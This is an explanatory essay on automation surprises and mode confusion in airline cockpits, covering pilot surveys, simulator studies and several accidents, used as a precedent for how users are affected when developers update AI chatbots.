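# Automation surprises in aviation as a precedent for updates to AI models

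## How pilots learn what automation will do, and how that can change

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its user doesn't expect, or fails to do something its user does expect. Researchers have studied these surprises in airline cockpits since the 1980s, when airliners began to carry computers that could follow a planned route almost from takeoff to landing. Pilots often reported them in early surveys, and some of these surprises have contributed to fatal accidents.

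Users of AI models now face a similar problem. A developer can change a chatbot while millions of people are using it, so it may stop behaving as they have learned to expect. Many recorded automation surprises in aviation, however, involved systems that had not changed since the pilots trained on them. The closest precedents for AI updates are therefore the cases in which the manufacturer changed the aircraft after pilots had learned to fly it.

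### Modes and the display that shows them

An autopilot, an autothrottle and a flight management computer do most of the automatic flying on an airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. The autothrottle sets engine power. The flight management computer stores the planned route, calculates a horizontal and vertical path along it, and sends that path to the other two.

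Pilots give the automation instructions in two places. On the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons usually just below the windscreen, a pilot dials in a single target, such as an altitude, and presses a button to make the aircraft fly to it. Pilots enter longer instructions on a keypad with a small screen. In research for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*) explained that a pilot can type in a whole sequence of targets and switch on the vertical and lateral navigation modes, and the aircraft then flies from one target to the next with no further input. This suits the long cruise, but near an airport, where a controller may want an immediate turn, pilots usually go back to the panel.

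A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to the same input or situation. Sarter and Woods described an airliner of their day on which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display. A descent at 2,500 feet per minute and a descent at 2.5 degrees looked almost identical there, and pilots had to check a separate mode indication to know which one the aircraft would fly. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, a 2.5-degree descent is roughly 600 feet per minute, so a pilot who intended that angle but was in vertical speed mode would descend about four times as fast as planned.

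Modes also determine whether an aircraft loses speed or climbs more slowly when its engines reach their limit. An aircraft can hold its speed with engine power or with the angle of its nose. If the autopilot is using the nose to hold a rate of climb, the autothrottle has to control speed, and once the engines are at their limit the speed falls. If the autopilot is using the nose to hold speed, the rate of climb falls instead. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), includes telling these two arrangements apart among its learning objectives.

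Pilots read the active modes from a small display called the flight mode annunciator, which usually sits across the top of the main flight screen, according to *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024), an article in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety. Each mode appears as an abbreviation, in most systems green if it is active and white or blue if it is armed, meaning that it will take over once some condition is met. SKYbrary gives the example of an aircraft flying a set heading towards the radio beam that marks a runway's centreline. HDG (heading) shows as active, and LOC (localizer, the beam) shows as armed. When the aircraft reaches the beam, LOC turns green and the aircraft follows the beam without anyone pressing anything at that moment.

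The FAA recommends that pilots check this display after every selection on the panel and again after any distraction. Some airlines have had crews call out every mode change, which the FAA says works well until the workload rises and crews stop making the callouts. ACT ARC, a committee that the FAA set up in 2014 to advise on airline training, puts less weight on callouts than on whether pilots understand what a mode will do and can anticipate the next one.

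### How a pilot comes to know the automation

To anticipate the automation's next mode, a pilot needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves that comes from training and experience. In the FAA's description of monitoring, the pilot compares this model with the instruments, and a mismatch should prompt action. A pilot whose model is inaccurate will see a mismatch when nothing is wrong or, worse, see none when something is.

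Formal learning starts with the type rating, a licence endorsement that US rules require of anyone who commands a large or jet-powered aircraft. Candidates study the manuals, practise in simulators and take a practical test. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the agency's guidance on how it sets these requirements, describes the rating as a one-time, permanent endorsement. The rating records the aircraft's make and type, and sometimes its series, but not its software version. Airlines add recurrent training and checks, and pilots keep learning on ordinary scheduled flights, known as line flying. When an aircraft introduces new systems, the FAA may recommend a period of line flying supervised by a company check pilot.

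All this schooling still leaves gaps. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots short written accounts of events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected, and asked them why it had happened. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. In the easiest case an aircraft flew straight through the localizer beam after a sharp turn, and 83.1% of the pilots who got that question gave only acceptable explanations. About half did so for an aircraft that would not turn just after takeoff, and about half for one that ignored a newly set altitude. For a late change of runway the figure was 29.2%. For a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions it was 21.3%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but those are head counts from the same table.)

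Only eight of these pilots had rated their own knowledge of automation as small or very small. They said they had learned most from airline training, the airline's materials and their own experience, yet neither flight hours nor the source of training predicted how well they did. The low scores may overstate the pilots' ignorance, because they answered on paper rather than in flight, and the questionnaire included a warning that some scenarios might not apply to the aircraft a pilot was then flying. The relative difficulty of the questions looks more reliable. Explanations got worse as the answer depended more on calculations inside the flight management computer that the crew cannot see. Mauro and colleagues recommend that airlines teach four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what happens when the aircraft reaches the target or fails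 to.

None of their scenarios turned on a change to the system. For changes, aviation has a separate procedure.

### Grading the differences between variants

Aircraft of one type come in variants, and a pilot who moves between variants may need differences training. US airline rules require this training to match the full initial course unless the regulator finds parts of it unnecessary. A Flight Standardization Board of FAA staff makes that decision, evaluating the aircraft and grading the differences from A to E. The examples below come from the FAA's guidance, mostly from sample tables that do not describe any particular aircraft.

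| Level | How the pilot learns the difference | Example from the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alone, from revised manual pages, bulletins or handouts | Takeoff/go-around guidance on the flight display starts at 12° instead of 8° |
| B | With help, such as a lecture, video or computer course | A new audio system |
| C | On a device that can train individual systems | Radio tuning through a different unit |
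| D | On a device that can fly manoeuvres in real time | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | In a full flight simulator, or in the aircraft with precautions | Some head-up displays |

Checking is graded separately from training, and its grade can be lower. In the sample table, the radio change calls for Level C training but Level A checking, so pilots are not tested on it at the time. Only Level E can lead to a separate type rating, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep a new variant similar to the old one.

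Level A is the grade most relevant to software because it is closest to a release note. The FAA writes that, once the pilot has the information, "understanding and compliance can be assumed", so it limits Level A to differences that a pilot will notice and easily accommodate, and to minor ones that do no harm if the pilot never reads about them or forgets them. In the sample, the change in takeoff guidance, which is a change to automation, is graded Level A.

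The manufacturer proposes the grades and the training, and the board can check the proposal by putting pilots through that training and testing them. The process starts from a list of differences. If the board judges that a difference does not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or the safety of the flight, it assigns no level, and the training leaves that difference out. If that judgment is wrong, pilots get no reading material or practice on the difference.

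### Three ways to be surprised

The behaviour that surprises a pilot may always have been part of the automation, or it may have been added after the pilot's training. The examples that follow are invented.

An **uncommanded mode change** happens when the automation switches modes by design, without a direct order from the pilot. Suppose a pilot asks for a climb of 2,500 feet per minute in a heavy aircraft on a hot day. The engines cannot sustain it, and the aircraft starts to slow. At a set limit, the automation drops the climb rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The mode display changes while the pilot is talking to a controller, and a minute later the aircraft is climbing at 900 feet per minute and the pilot cannot think why. The manual describes this behaviour, and every aircraft of the type has always done it. The same thing can happen with a chatbot that has a cautious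 setting for medical questions. A user getting help with a short story set in a hospital mentions a drug dose and suddenly receives two stiff lines of advice, because of a rule that was in place before the user signed up.

The cockpit half of that example resembles real events. Sarter and Woods collected reports from Boeing 737-300 pilots whose aircraft had left the selected vertical speed mode when the airspeed strayed too far, which sharply changed the rate of climb or descent. The remedies for such cases are clearer displays, simpler modes and better training.

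A **version change** is a difference in behaviour between the system a user learned on and the one now in use. For example, an airline might load new software into its flight management computers. The old version kept the altitude limits a crew had typed in when they picked a different runway, but the new version deletes them. The pilot read a bulletin explaining this six weeks ago. When a controller changes the runway late, the pilot does what worked for five years, and the computer deletes the limits. Similarly, a chatbot developer might announce that a new version gives shorter answers, and an office worker whose standard request used to produce a full page of summary now gets three sentences. Both people can find out what happened if they know where to look.

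Sarter and Woods found a real case of this almost by accident. During their survey, three slightly different versions of the 737-300's flight management software were in use, and they did not all use the same format for entering an altitude restriction. When pilots used a format that worked in one version, another version rejected it with the message "Invalid Entry", which gave no hint of the right format. Although the versions differed here only in how pilots had to type an instruction, the difference caused trouble for crews working under time pressure.

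An **undisclosed change** is a version change that the maker does not tell users about. Suppose a manufacturer alters the point at which the autothrottle adds power during a steep turn, without updating the manual. The pilot feels the power come on early and considers a broken sensor, a wrong button or a bad memory, but not a design change, because no document in the cockpit mentions one. Similarly, suppose a teacher uses a chatbot to mark essays against a fixed scheme. The maker changes the model without notice and keeps the product name, and the marks rise by half a grade. She concludes that her class has improved. The best-known real case in aviation is MCAS, software that could push down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX without a pilot's command, and that Boeing left out of the pilots' manual.

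These categories can overlap. An undisclosed change may be a new uncommanded action, as with MCAS. Disclosure also comes in degrees. A maker may tell the regulator and the airlines but not the pilots, or may publish the change on a page that few people open.

### What a developer alters in a model update

A model update is any change by a developer to a deployed AI system's behaviour. The deepest kind changes the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A developer can train these further or swap in a different set. Without changing the parameters, it can also rewrite the instructions, text that the product gives the model before the user's first message to govern things such as tone, length and forbidden subjects. Or it can change the routing, the rules that send each request to one of several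 models, for example by sending some questions to a small, quick model instead of a large, slow one.

An AI product can keep its name through all of this because the name refers to a service, not a fixed piece of software. The model runs on the developer's computers, so new instructions can reach every user within hours without anyone installing anything. A pilot's type rating is somewhat similar, since it records an aircraft type and not a software version, but the airline has to load new software and the regulator has a procedure for assessing what is different.

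Disclosure is also harder for AI developers than for aircraft makers. Engineers write the rules by which an autopilot changes mode, so a manufacturer can in principle list every rule it has altered. Retraining a model changes its behaviour in ways that nobody specified. The developer can announce that it has changed the model and report the differences it found in testing, but it cannot list the changes it has not found.

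### Learning by use alone

Developers publish guides to chatbots and some employers run courses, but nobody has to read a guide, take a course or pass an exam before using one. Users learn what to expect from the answers they get. Pilots also learn from experience, as their answers to Mauro and colleagues show, but they take a course as well and can consult a manual when the aircraft does something odd. No manual sets out what a chatbot will answer to a given question, and most chatbots have nothing as specific as an aircraft's mode display.

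A user whose expectations come entirely from one version of a model has nothing else to rely on when the developer replaces it, and may not notice the replacement. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed, so a single strange reply is weak evidence of an update. To detect one, the user would need to have saved old questions and answers, then ask each question again several times.

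## Surveys and simulator tests of surprised pilots, 1986–1994

In the late 1980s, cockpit automation still surprised many airline pilots after more than a year on the same aircraft, despite courses, manuals and simulator practice. Most of the surprises they described came from automation working as its designers intended. Some came from differences between software versions, and these are the most relevant to AI model updates.

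### Early ratings from Boeing 757 pilots

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a three-year study of crews at two US airlines, produced some of the earliest figures. The crews flew the Boeing 757, a "glass cockpit" airliner, which has computer-generated displays in place of some of the older dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage a flight.

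Wiener asked volunteer pilots in 1986 and again in 1987 to rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% agreed that its flight management system, the route computer together with the panel and keypads that pilots use to instruct it, still had modes and features they did not understand. Faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation, since Wiener described the equipment as highly reliable in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a short summary of his research.

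A pilot could agree with the statement about surprises because of one frightening descent or because a display had once changed at an odd moment, so the ratings don't show how serious the surprises were. They also don't separate surprises caused by old behaviour from those caused by new behaviour. The attitudes seem to have lasted. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, got similar answers from 757 and 767 pilots at another airline in 1998, although pilots with more hours on those aircraft reported less surprise.

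### What surprised 737 pilots

Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and also asked them to describe every surprise they could remember. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. The pilots who replied had flown the 737-300 for 944 hours on average.

Of the pilots with under 1,200 hours of line flying on the aircraft, 79% agreed that its automation still surprised them and 51% agreed that there were modes they did not understand. Across all the replies, 45% agreed with the statement about modes. Among the 104 pilots who had not flown a glass-cockpit aircraft before, 54% said there were modes they did not understand, compared with two of the 19 who had.

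These percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general, because only 15% of the pilots replied and those with a surprise to describe had more reason to respond. The pilots' descriptions of their surprises are more useful. Sarter and Woods sorted them into categories, leaving out any surprise that only one pilot mentioned.

| Subject of the reports | Number | What pilots described |
|---|---|---|
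| Vertical navigation | 63 | Descents that started late, felt abrupt or followed a path the crew could not picture |
| Rejected data entries | 54 | An altitude restriction typed in a format that the computer would not accept |
| Uncommanded mode changes | 28 | A switch of mode on reaching a target or a protective limit |
| Rarely used functions | 14 | Modes that pilots seldom needed and did not think critical |
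| Flight director | 11 | Guidance bars that called for a pitch that seemed wrong or abrupt |
| Active targets | 10 | Uncertainty about which altitude or speed the aircraft was following |
| Choice of methods | 10 | Too many ways to do the same job |
| Linked data | 9 | A value changed on one page that stayed the same on another |
| Partial failures | 3 | Uncertainty about which functions still worked |

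Vertical navigation drew the most reports. In one case, a controller told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but left 31,000 feet in the computer as their cruising altitude. The aircraft stayed level when it reached the displayed descent point, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out what had gone wrong. They then started the descent themselves. The planned path was already below the aircraft, so the computer descended at 6,000 feet per minute to reach it. That rate triggered an air traffic control alert, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

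Pilots who wrote about linked data described a similar problem. A crew slows the aircraft during the cruise by typing a lower speed on the cruise page. The descent page keeps the old, higher speed, so the aircraft speeds up when the crew expects it to slow down.

Most of the 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes concerned the reversion out of vertical speed mode described earlier. In these cases the computer followed rules that the pilots had never learned or had lost track of. Sarter and Woods connect only the rejected entries to differences in the software.

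### Three software versions in use at once

Just over a quarter of the reports concerned rejected entries, a problem caused by the 737-300's three software versions. It happened most often when pilots tried to enter a new crossing restriction, an instruction to pass a named point at a given altitude, during an approach. Some rejected entries contributed to altitude violations, in which an aircraft strays from its required altitude.

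Sarter and Woods give no individual case, but the likely sequence begins when a controller assigns a new restriction a few minutes before the aircraft reaches the point where it applies. The pilot types it in the format that worked on their previous aircraft, gets "Invalid Entry", and tries again. Meanwhile, the aircraft stays on its old path and crosses the point too high.

This is the study's direct evidence on version change, and it shows that a small difference can matter. All three versions could accept the restriction, and each aircraft would then have flown it. But a format that contributed to altitude violations would be hard to describe as easy to accommodate or safe to forget. The FAA's present guidance requires both for Level A training, a bulletin that the pilot reads alone, though the difference looks on paper like a candidate for that level.

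The 54 reports cover only incidents that pilots chose to describe, so they give no rate per flight. Sarter and Woods do not say how many of the incidents led to altitude violations. They also do not say whether the airline had told its pilots about the formats, so the pilots may have forgotten a notice or never received one.

The rejected entries were also easy to notice because pilots saw an "Invalid Entry" message. A difference in how the aircraft flies would produce no such message, so a survey that relies on pilots' memories would probably pick up fewer cases of it.

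In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998), Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège who worked with the flight training department of the Belgian airline Sabena, wrote out 44 rules by which four of the 737's modes switch on and off. One rule covers the reversion out of vertical speed mode, which happens when the airspeed drops 5 knots below its target. He notes that this threshold depends on the update version of the flight management computer. Two aircraft that looked the same from the pilot's seat could therefore make the same uncommanded mode change at different speeds. Javaux did not study how pilots coped with that difference.

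Sarter and Woods noted that an aircraft's software changes throughout its life, and concluded that the people who manage those changes should take account of their effects on crews.

### The simulator flight

A survey can only collect the surprises that pilots noticed. To see how pilots behaved, Sarter sat in on 15 simulator sessions with ten crews who were moving to the 737-300. With few exceptions, the crews learned the basic operations within their first three sessions. In the later sessions, their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot who could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off would have difficulty applying that knowledge to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but fails to use when a situation calls for it.

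Sarter and Woods then designed an experiment, published in 1994, based on the problems that the survey and training sessions had revealed. Of the twenty airline pilots who took part, fourteen had considerable line experience on the 737-300 and six were about to finish their training on it. Each flew a simulated trip of about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind them, recorded what the pilot did, and introduced failures.

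The researchers planted events so that every pilot faced situations that might not come up in months of ordinary flying. During a climb, the instructor overrode the active mode by pulling on the control column, and the pilot had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the chosen altitude. Late in the approach, the observer cut the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. In quiet moments, the researchers also asked pilots what the automation would do next, or what they themselves would do in an event that the simulation left out.

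Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing a route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering crossing restrictions. Many of the rejected entries in the survey involved crossing restrictions, but most pilots entered them easily in a single trainer with no hurry. This supports the view that time pressure and the mixture of versions, rather than the difficulty of the task, caused the trouble on real flights.

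The pilots handled the unusual events poorly. The researchers asked each pilot how to cancel the automatic approach mode late in the descent, as a crew would have to if a controller suddenly ordered a turn to avoid other traffic. Only three could name all three methods, and seven could name none. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the glideslope signal had failed, although they were looking at the display from which the indications had disappeared. Only one pilot predicted the full sequence of mode indications during the take-off run.

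Line experience helped with some tasks. All 14 experienced pilots could program a descent to avoid traffic while cruising, but five of the six trainees could not. Nine of the 14 knew what would happen if they asked for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, and none of the trainees did. Sarter and Woods saw major differences between the two groups on only three tasks, which did not include the abandoned take-off.

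Twenty volunteers are too few for precise percentages. The trainer had working instruments, but it did not move, and pilots could not fly it by hand below 1,000 feet. One observer wrote down the results as they happened, because the researchers expected pilots and their unions to refuse to take part if the sessions were filmed. The test was in some ways harder than a real flight, since the instructor was not there to catch mistakes as a colleague would, and in some ways easier, since the researchers told pilots not to hurry. These limitations do not explain why the same pilots, in the same trainer, did well on routine tasks and poorly on rare ones.

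### Rejecting a take-off at 40 knots

The abandoned take-off, which pilots call a rejected take-off, gave the most striking result. Just before departure, the researchers asked each pilot how to stop the aircraft at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Most gave an answer that would have been right at a higher speed. At 40 knots it can go wrong like this:

1. At the start of the run, the pilot pushes the thrust levers part of the way forward and presses a button. The autothrottle then moves the levers on to the take-off setting. Its mode is N1, after the measure of engine speed that it is trying to reach.
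2. At 40 knots the pilot decides to stop and pulls the levers back to idle. The autothrottle does not disconnect, and it remains in N1 mode with the take-off setting as its target.
3. The pilot lets go of the levers. The autothrottle pushes them forward again, and the engines power up while the pilot is trying to stop.

The correct procedure is to disconnect the autothrottle and then pull the levers back. At 64 knots the autothrottle changes to a mode called THR HOLD (throttle hold), in which it no longer moves the levers. Javaux explains that if the pilot pulls them back in that mode, the autothrottle disconnects by itself. Pulling the levers back is therefore enough on its own only above 64 knots.

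Sixteen of the 20 pilots answered along the lines of "Throttles back, reversers, and manual brakes". When the researchers then asked directly whether they would disconnect the autothrottle, three realised that they had left it out. Two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case. The remaining four of the 20 had mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle at once, although one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. Sarter and Woods counted 13 pilots who did not understand how the autothrottle controls a take-off, and another three who understood it but did not apply what they knew.

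Some pilots objected afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted it, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. The experiment cannot settle the point, since the pilots only described the manoeuvre. Sixteen of the 20 gave an incomplete procedure, but some of them might have felt the levers move and stopped them in time.

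Training helps to explain the mistake. According to Javaux, pilots usually practise rejected take-offs close to V1, the highest speed at which they can still decide to stop, because a stop from that speed is the most dangerous. The autothrottle is in THR HOLD by then, so pulling the levers back works every time. Practice therefore reinforces a rule that fails at 40 knots, a speed at which few pilots ever have to stop. The autothrottle had not changed since these pilots trained on it, but their understanding of it had been incomplete from the start.

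### Gaps that pilots did not know about

Javaux gives a general explanation for such gaps. A rule for a mode usually has several conditions, and pilots gradually forget the ones that are true almost every time they use the mode, because those conditions never seem to make a difference.

His clearest example is the button that makes the aircraft hold its present altitude. It does not work once the aircraft is following the glideslope down to a runway. Pilots press it several times on a normal flight, nearly always before that stage, so many come to remember only that it holds the altitude. When a controller asks for a level-off during the final descent, instructors see these pilots press the button repeatedly with no result.

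A less visible case follows a go-around, when a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. With two autopilots engaged, the aircraft levels off automatically at the selected altitude only if it began the go-around more than 1,000 feet below that altitude and its tail trim suits a single autopilot. Both conditions usually hold, but if either does not, the aircraft climbs past the altitude where the crew expects it to level off.

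The account fits the experiment well, but the evidence for it was thin in 1998. Javaux had no measurements of how often each condition came up. He relied on instructors' estimates, and he noted that some of the instructors rarely flew ordinary services.

Pilots were often unaware of these gaps. One told the researchers after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods give three reasons why ordinary flying leaves such gaps in place:

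- Pilots can avoid whatever they don't understand. When a situation gets complicated, they go back to a few familiar modes on the mode control panel.
- Situations that would expose a mistaken belief seldom arise.
- When one does arise, the displays often give too little information for the pilot to see what the automation did and why, so the pilot learns little from it.

Sarter and Woods had weaker evidence that pilots overestimated their own knowledge than that the knowledge had gaps. The experiment revealed more problems, and worse ones, than the survey ratings had led them to expect. However, the surveys and the experiment involved different pilots, and the researchers had chosen the simulator events because they were likely to cause trouble. They wrote only of "some indication" that pilots were overconfident.

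If they were right, surveys like these give figures that are too low. A pilot who has never thought about stopping at 40 knots will disagree with the statement that there are modes he doesn't understand. Wiener's 20% includes only the pilots who knew there was something they didn't understand, which may partly explain why so many more of his pilots reported surprises.

The same reasoning applies to a software change. If an update moved the start of THR HOLD from 64 knots to 80, a pilot could fly the updated aircraft for years without noticing, because every normal take-off would feel the same. The difference would appear only if the pilot decided to stop between those two speeds and had to pull back the levers while the autothrottle was still pushing them forward.

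Sarter and Woods recommended ongoing training that puts even experienced pilots into rare situations, where they can discover their mistakes safely. Instructors for this training need to know what the automation does, and written sources did not always explain it. When Javaux tried to list the rules for his four modes, he found the 737's operations manual sometimes incomplete and sometimes wrong. He had to fill the gaps from a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and several simulator sessions.

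## Accidents and the dispute over mode confusion, 1991–2017

In December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) aircraft crashed partly because of an automatic thrust function that nobody at the airline knew existed. The airline's manuals for that model described the function correctly, unlike the 737 manual that Javaux worked from. By the spring of 1994, two more airliners had crashed after their crews misunderstood or fought the automation. The FAA then reviewed how crews work with modern cockpits, and researchers argued over whether terms such as "mode confusion" explained accidents or only named them.

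### A thrust function unknown to the airline

SAS flight 751 left Stockholm's Arlanda airport on 27 December 1991 with 129 people on board and clear ice on its wings that de-icing had not removed. The aircraft was an MD-81, which has two engines at the tail. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), the ice broke off at lift-off and went into the engines. The damage made them prone to surging, a breakdown of internal airflow that can destroy an engine. Pilots normally stop a surge by reducing power, but on this flight an automatic function added power.

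Some airlines, though not SAS, cut power soon after take-off to reduce noise. If an engine fails at that point, the other one has to speed up quickly, so the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, added a function that does this automatically. The FAA certified it in March 1983, and it became standard equipment even for airlines that never cut power. Its later name was Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR). Among other triggers, it came on when the two engines differed by at least 0.25 in pressure ratio, a measure of thrust, and by at least 7% in fan speed. The flight recorder shows what followed, timed from the moment the captain began to raise the nose:

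- **25 seconds:** The right engine surged. The pressure ratios differed by 0.286 and the fan speeds by 19.4%, so ATR came on within a second.
- **35 seconds:** The autothrottle began to push both thrust levers forward.
- **43 seconds:** By now the captain had pulled the right lever back slightly, too little to stop the surging.
- **64 seconds:** The left engine began to surge. Its lever was at 89% of full travel, compared with about 70% at the first surge.
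- **76 to 78 seconds:** The right engine failed, then the left.

The captain glided the aircraft into a field, where it broke into three pieces. Everyone survived, although one passenger suffered a disabling back injury.

ATR affected the damaged engine because the autothrottle always moves both levers together. When the FAA approved ATR, it had not foreseen that a surge could trigger it. The Swedish investigators thought the left engine would probably not have surged at its original thrust. If the crew had also reduced power enough on the right, both engines would probably have kept running and the aircraft could have returned to the airport. The investigators still mainly blamed the airline's de-icing, and listed ATR and the pilots' lack of training on surges as contributing causes.

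The cockpit had no warning lamp for ATR. The pilots could have detected it from the mode display, where CLMP (levers clamped in place) changed to EPR G/A (thrust for a go-around), from two buttons on another panel, or from the movement of the levers. They noticed none of these. The manuals described the function under headings about noise abatement and a take-off mode, and did not use the name ATR until 1992, so SAS pilots could not have looked it up by name.

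The Swedish investigators thought SAS should have learned of the function by reading the manuals carefully. Thomas Haueter of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in the inquiry, rejected the finding that SAS did not know about it, because McDonnell Douglas had supplied the information. This shows that SAS should have known about the function, but not that its pilots did. Haueter's criticism of the crew is stronger. The first officer had said aloud that he thought the problem was a compressor stall, another name for a surge, and Haueter argued that pilots who recognised a surge should have cut the power.

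For these pilots, ATR was an uncommanded mode change. It had been added to the MD-80 series eight years before SAS received this aircraft, and the captain had 590 hours on the type and the first officer 76. Nothing in the Swedish report suggests that either had learned on an MD-80 without it. For them it was still much like an undisclosed change, because the manufacturer's description of it had reached the airline but not the pilots. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation recommended a way to switch ATR off. It also wanted limits on approving new versions of old aircraft without a new type certificate, since the MD-81 had been approved in 1980 as an extension of the DC-9's 1965 approval.

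### The descent towards Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The crew had planned to use the instrument landing system on the opposite runway and then circle to land. The controller warned that this would cause a delay, so they switched to an approach that used a radio beacon for direction and distance. The beacon gave no vertical guidance, so the crew had to set the descent themselves, and they began it at about the right place. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis of the investigation, gives the normal descent rate from there as about 800 feet per minute and the aircraft's rate as 3,300. The aircraft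 struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300.

*Air Inter Flight 148*, an encyclopaedia article, gives the usual explanation that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "33" while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would have been only about 800 feet per minute. Sarter and Woods had described the same confusion on a display shared by the two modes. But the French investigators reached no definitive explanation for the descent rate, and they did not rule out a fault in the control panel. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* records that they thought the design of the controls for the vertical modes could have contributed in any case.

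The captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 on the A320, which he had qualified to fly four months earlier. In December 1991 he had reported that another A320 had sped up to 5,000 feet per minute while levelling off from a descent, and that he had overridden the autopilot to stop it. Air Inter and Airbus could not explain that event either, but suggested a sudden change in the wind or his use of the airbrakes.

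A simulator experiment suggests that a crew could easily have missed the wrong mode. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, had pilots fly approaches in which they expected to descend at a set angle. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode, and the aircraft dropped below the intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to notice the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off the path. Because the experimenter selected the mode, the result doesn't show how pilots come to choose the wrong one.

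If the usual explanation of flight 148 is right, the crew was mistaken about which mode was active, but the automation never changed mode on its own. The explanation also doesn't require any change to the A320 since the captain trained on it. The accident was therefore a case of mode confusion that fits none of the three kinds set out earlier.

### A modification not yet installed at Nagoya

China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The crew tried to continue the approach, and the autopilot came on in go-around mode while the first officer was pushing the control column forward to descend. The autopilot adjusted the tailplane to raise the nose. On this aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot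 in go-around mode.

When the captain finally decided to go around, the tailplane was close to its nose-up limit. As the engines went to high power, the nose pitched up steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reported in 1996 that in 1993 Airbus had recommended a modification that would make the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode. China Airlines had planned to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair, and the accident aircraft did not have it.

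The crew was therefore flying an aircraft with the old behaviour, although a better version existed. Installing the modification would have been a version change, and it would probably have saved lives. It would also have created a hazard while an airline's fleet had both versions, as with the three software versions on the 737-300. A pilot used to the modified aircraft might push the column of an unmodified one and expect the autopilot to disengage.

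| Accident | What the automation did | Role of any change to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| SAS 751 | Raised thrust on both engines after one surged: an uncommanded mode change | The maker had added the function years earlier, but the airline had missed it |
| Air Inter 148 | Probably flew a number as a rate that the crew meant as an angle: mode confusion | None needed to explain the crash |
| China Airlines 140 | Moved the tailplane nose-up while the pilot pushed the nose down | The maker had recommended a modification that the airline had not yet installed |

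### The 1996 review and the A320 study

By then the US regulator had set up a team to examine the modern cockpit. As the review was about to begin, the aviation news service FlightGlobal reported that hardly any pilots wanted to return to traditional instruments. But automation meant to simplify their work confused some of them, and mode confusion had already led to serious incidents and fatal accidents.

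The team published *The Interface Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* in June 1996. According to Learmount, a FlightGlobal journalist, its main conclusion was that the difficulties were connected and came from the aviation system as a whole, so they needed "system solutions, not just point solutions". Mode confusion was the team's prime example of a latent weakness that could cause an accident. In a second article, Learmount wrote that the team severely criticized pilot training on modern equipment and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design. The team also found that pilots differed widely over which mode to use in each part of a flight, and over whether to use the automation or switch it off when something unusual happened.

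When a problem is attributed to the whole system, many organisations share the work of fixing it, and each can reasonably wait for another to start. Airlines still felt pressure to act. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted their US trade body, the Air Transport Association, as wanting near-term action by airlines or their pilots to prevent common mode errors. The foundation also described an international effort to replace approaches without full vertical guidance, the kind flown at Strasbourg, with ones that use the guidance systems airliners already have.

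Nadine Sarter and David Woods, two members of the FAA team, had done the 737-300 studies. They next studied the A320, whose automation acted more independently and had more links between its parts, and began by collecting pilots' accounts of being surprised by it. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000), pilots then flew a complete simulated flight instead of a set of separate tasks, and mode errors and automation surprises still occurred.

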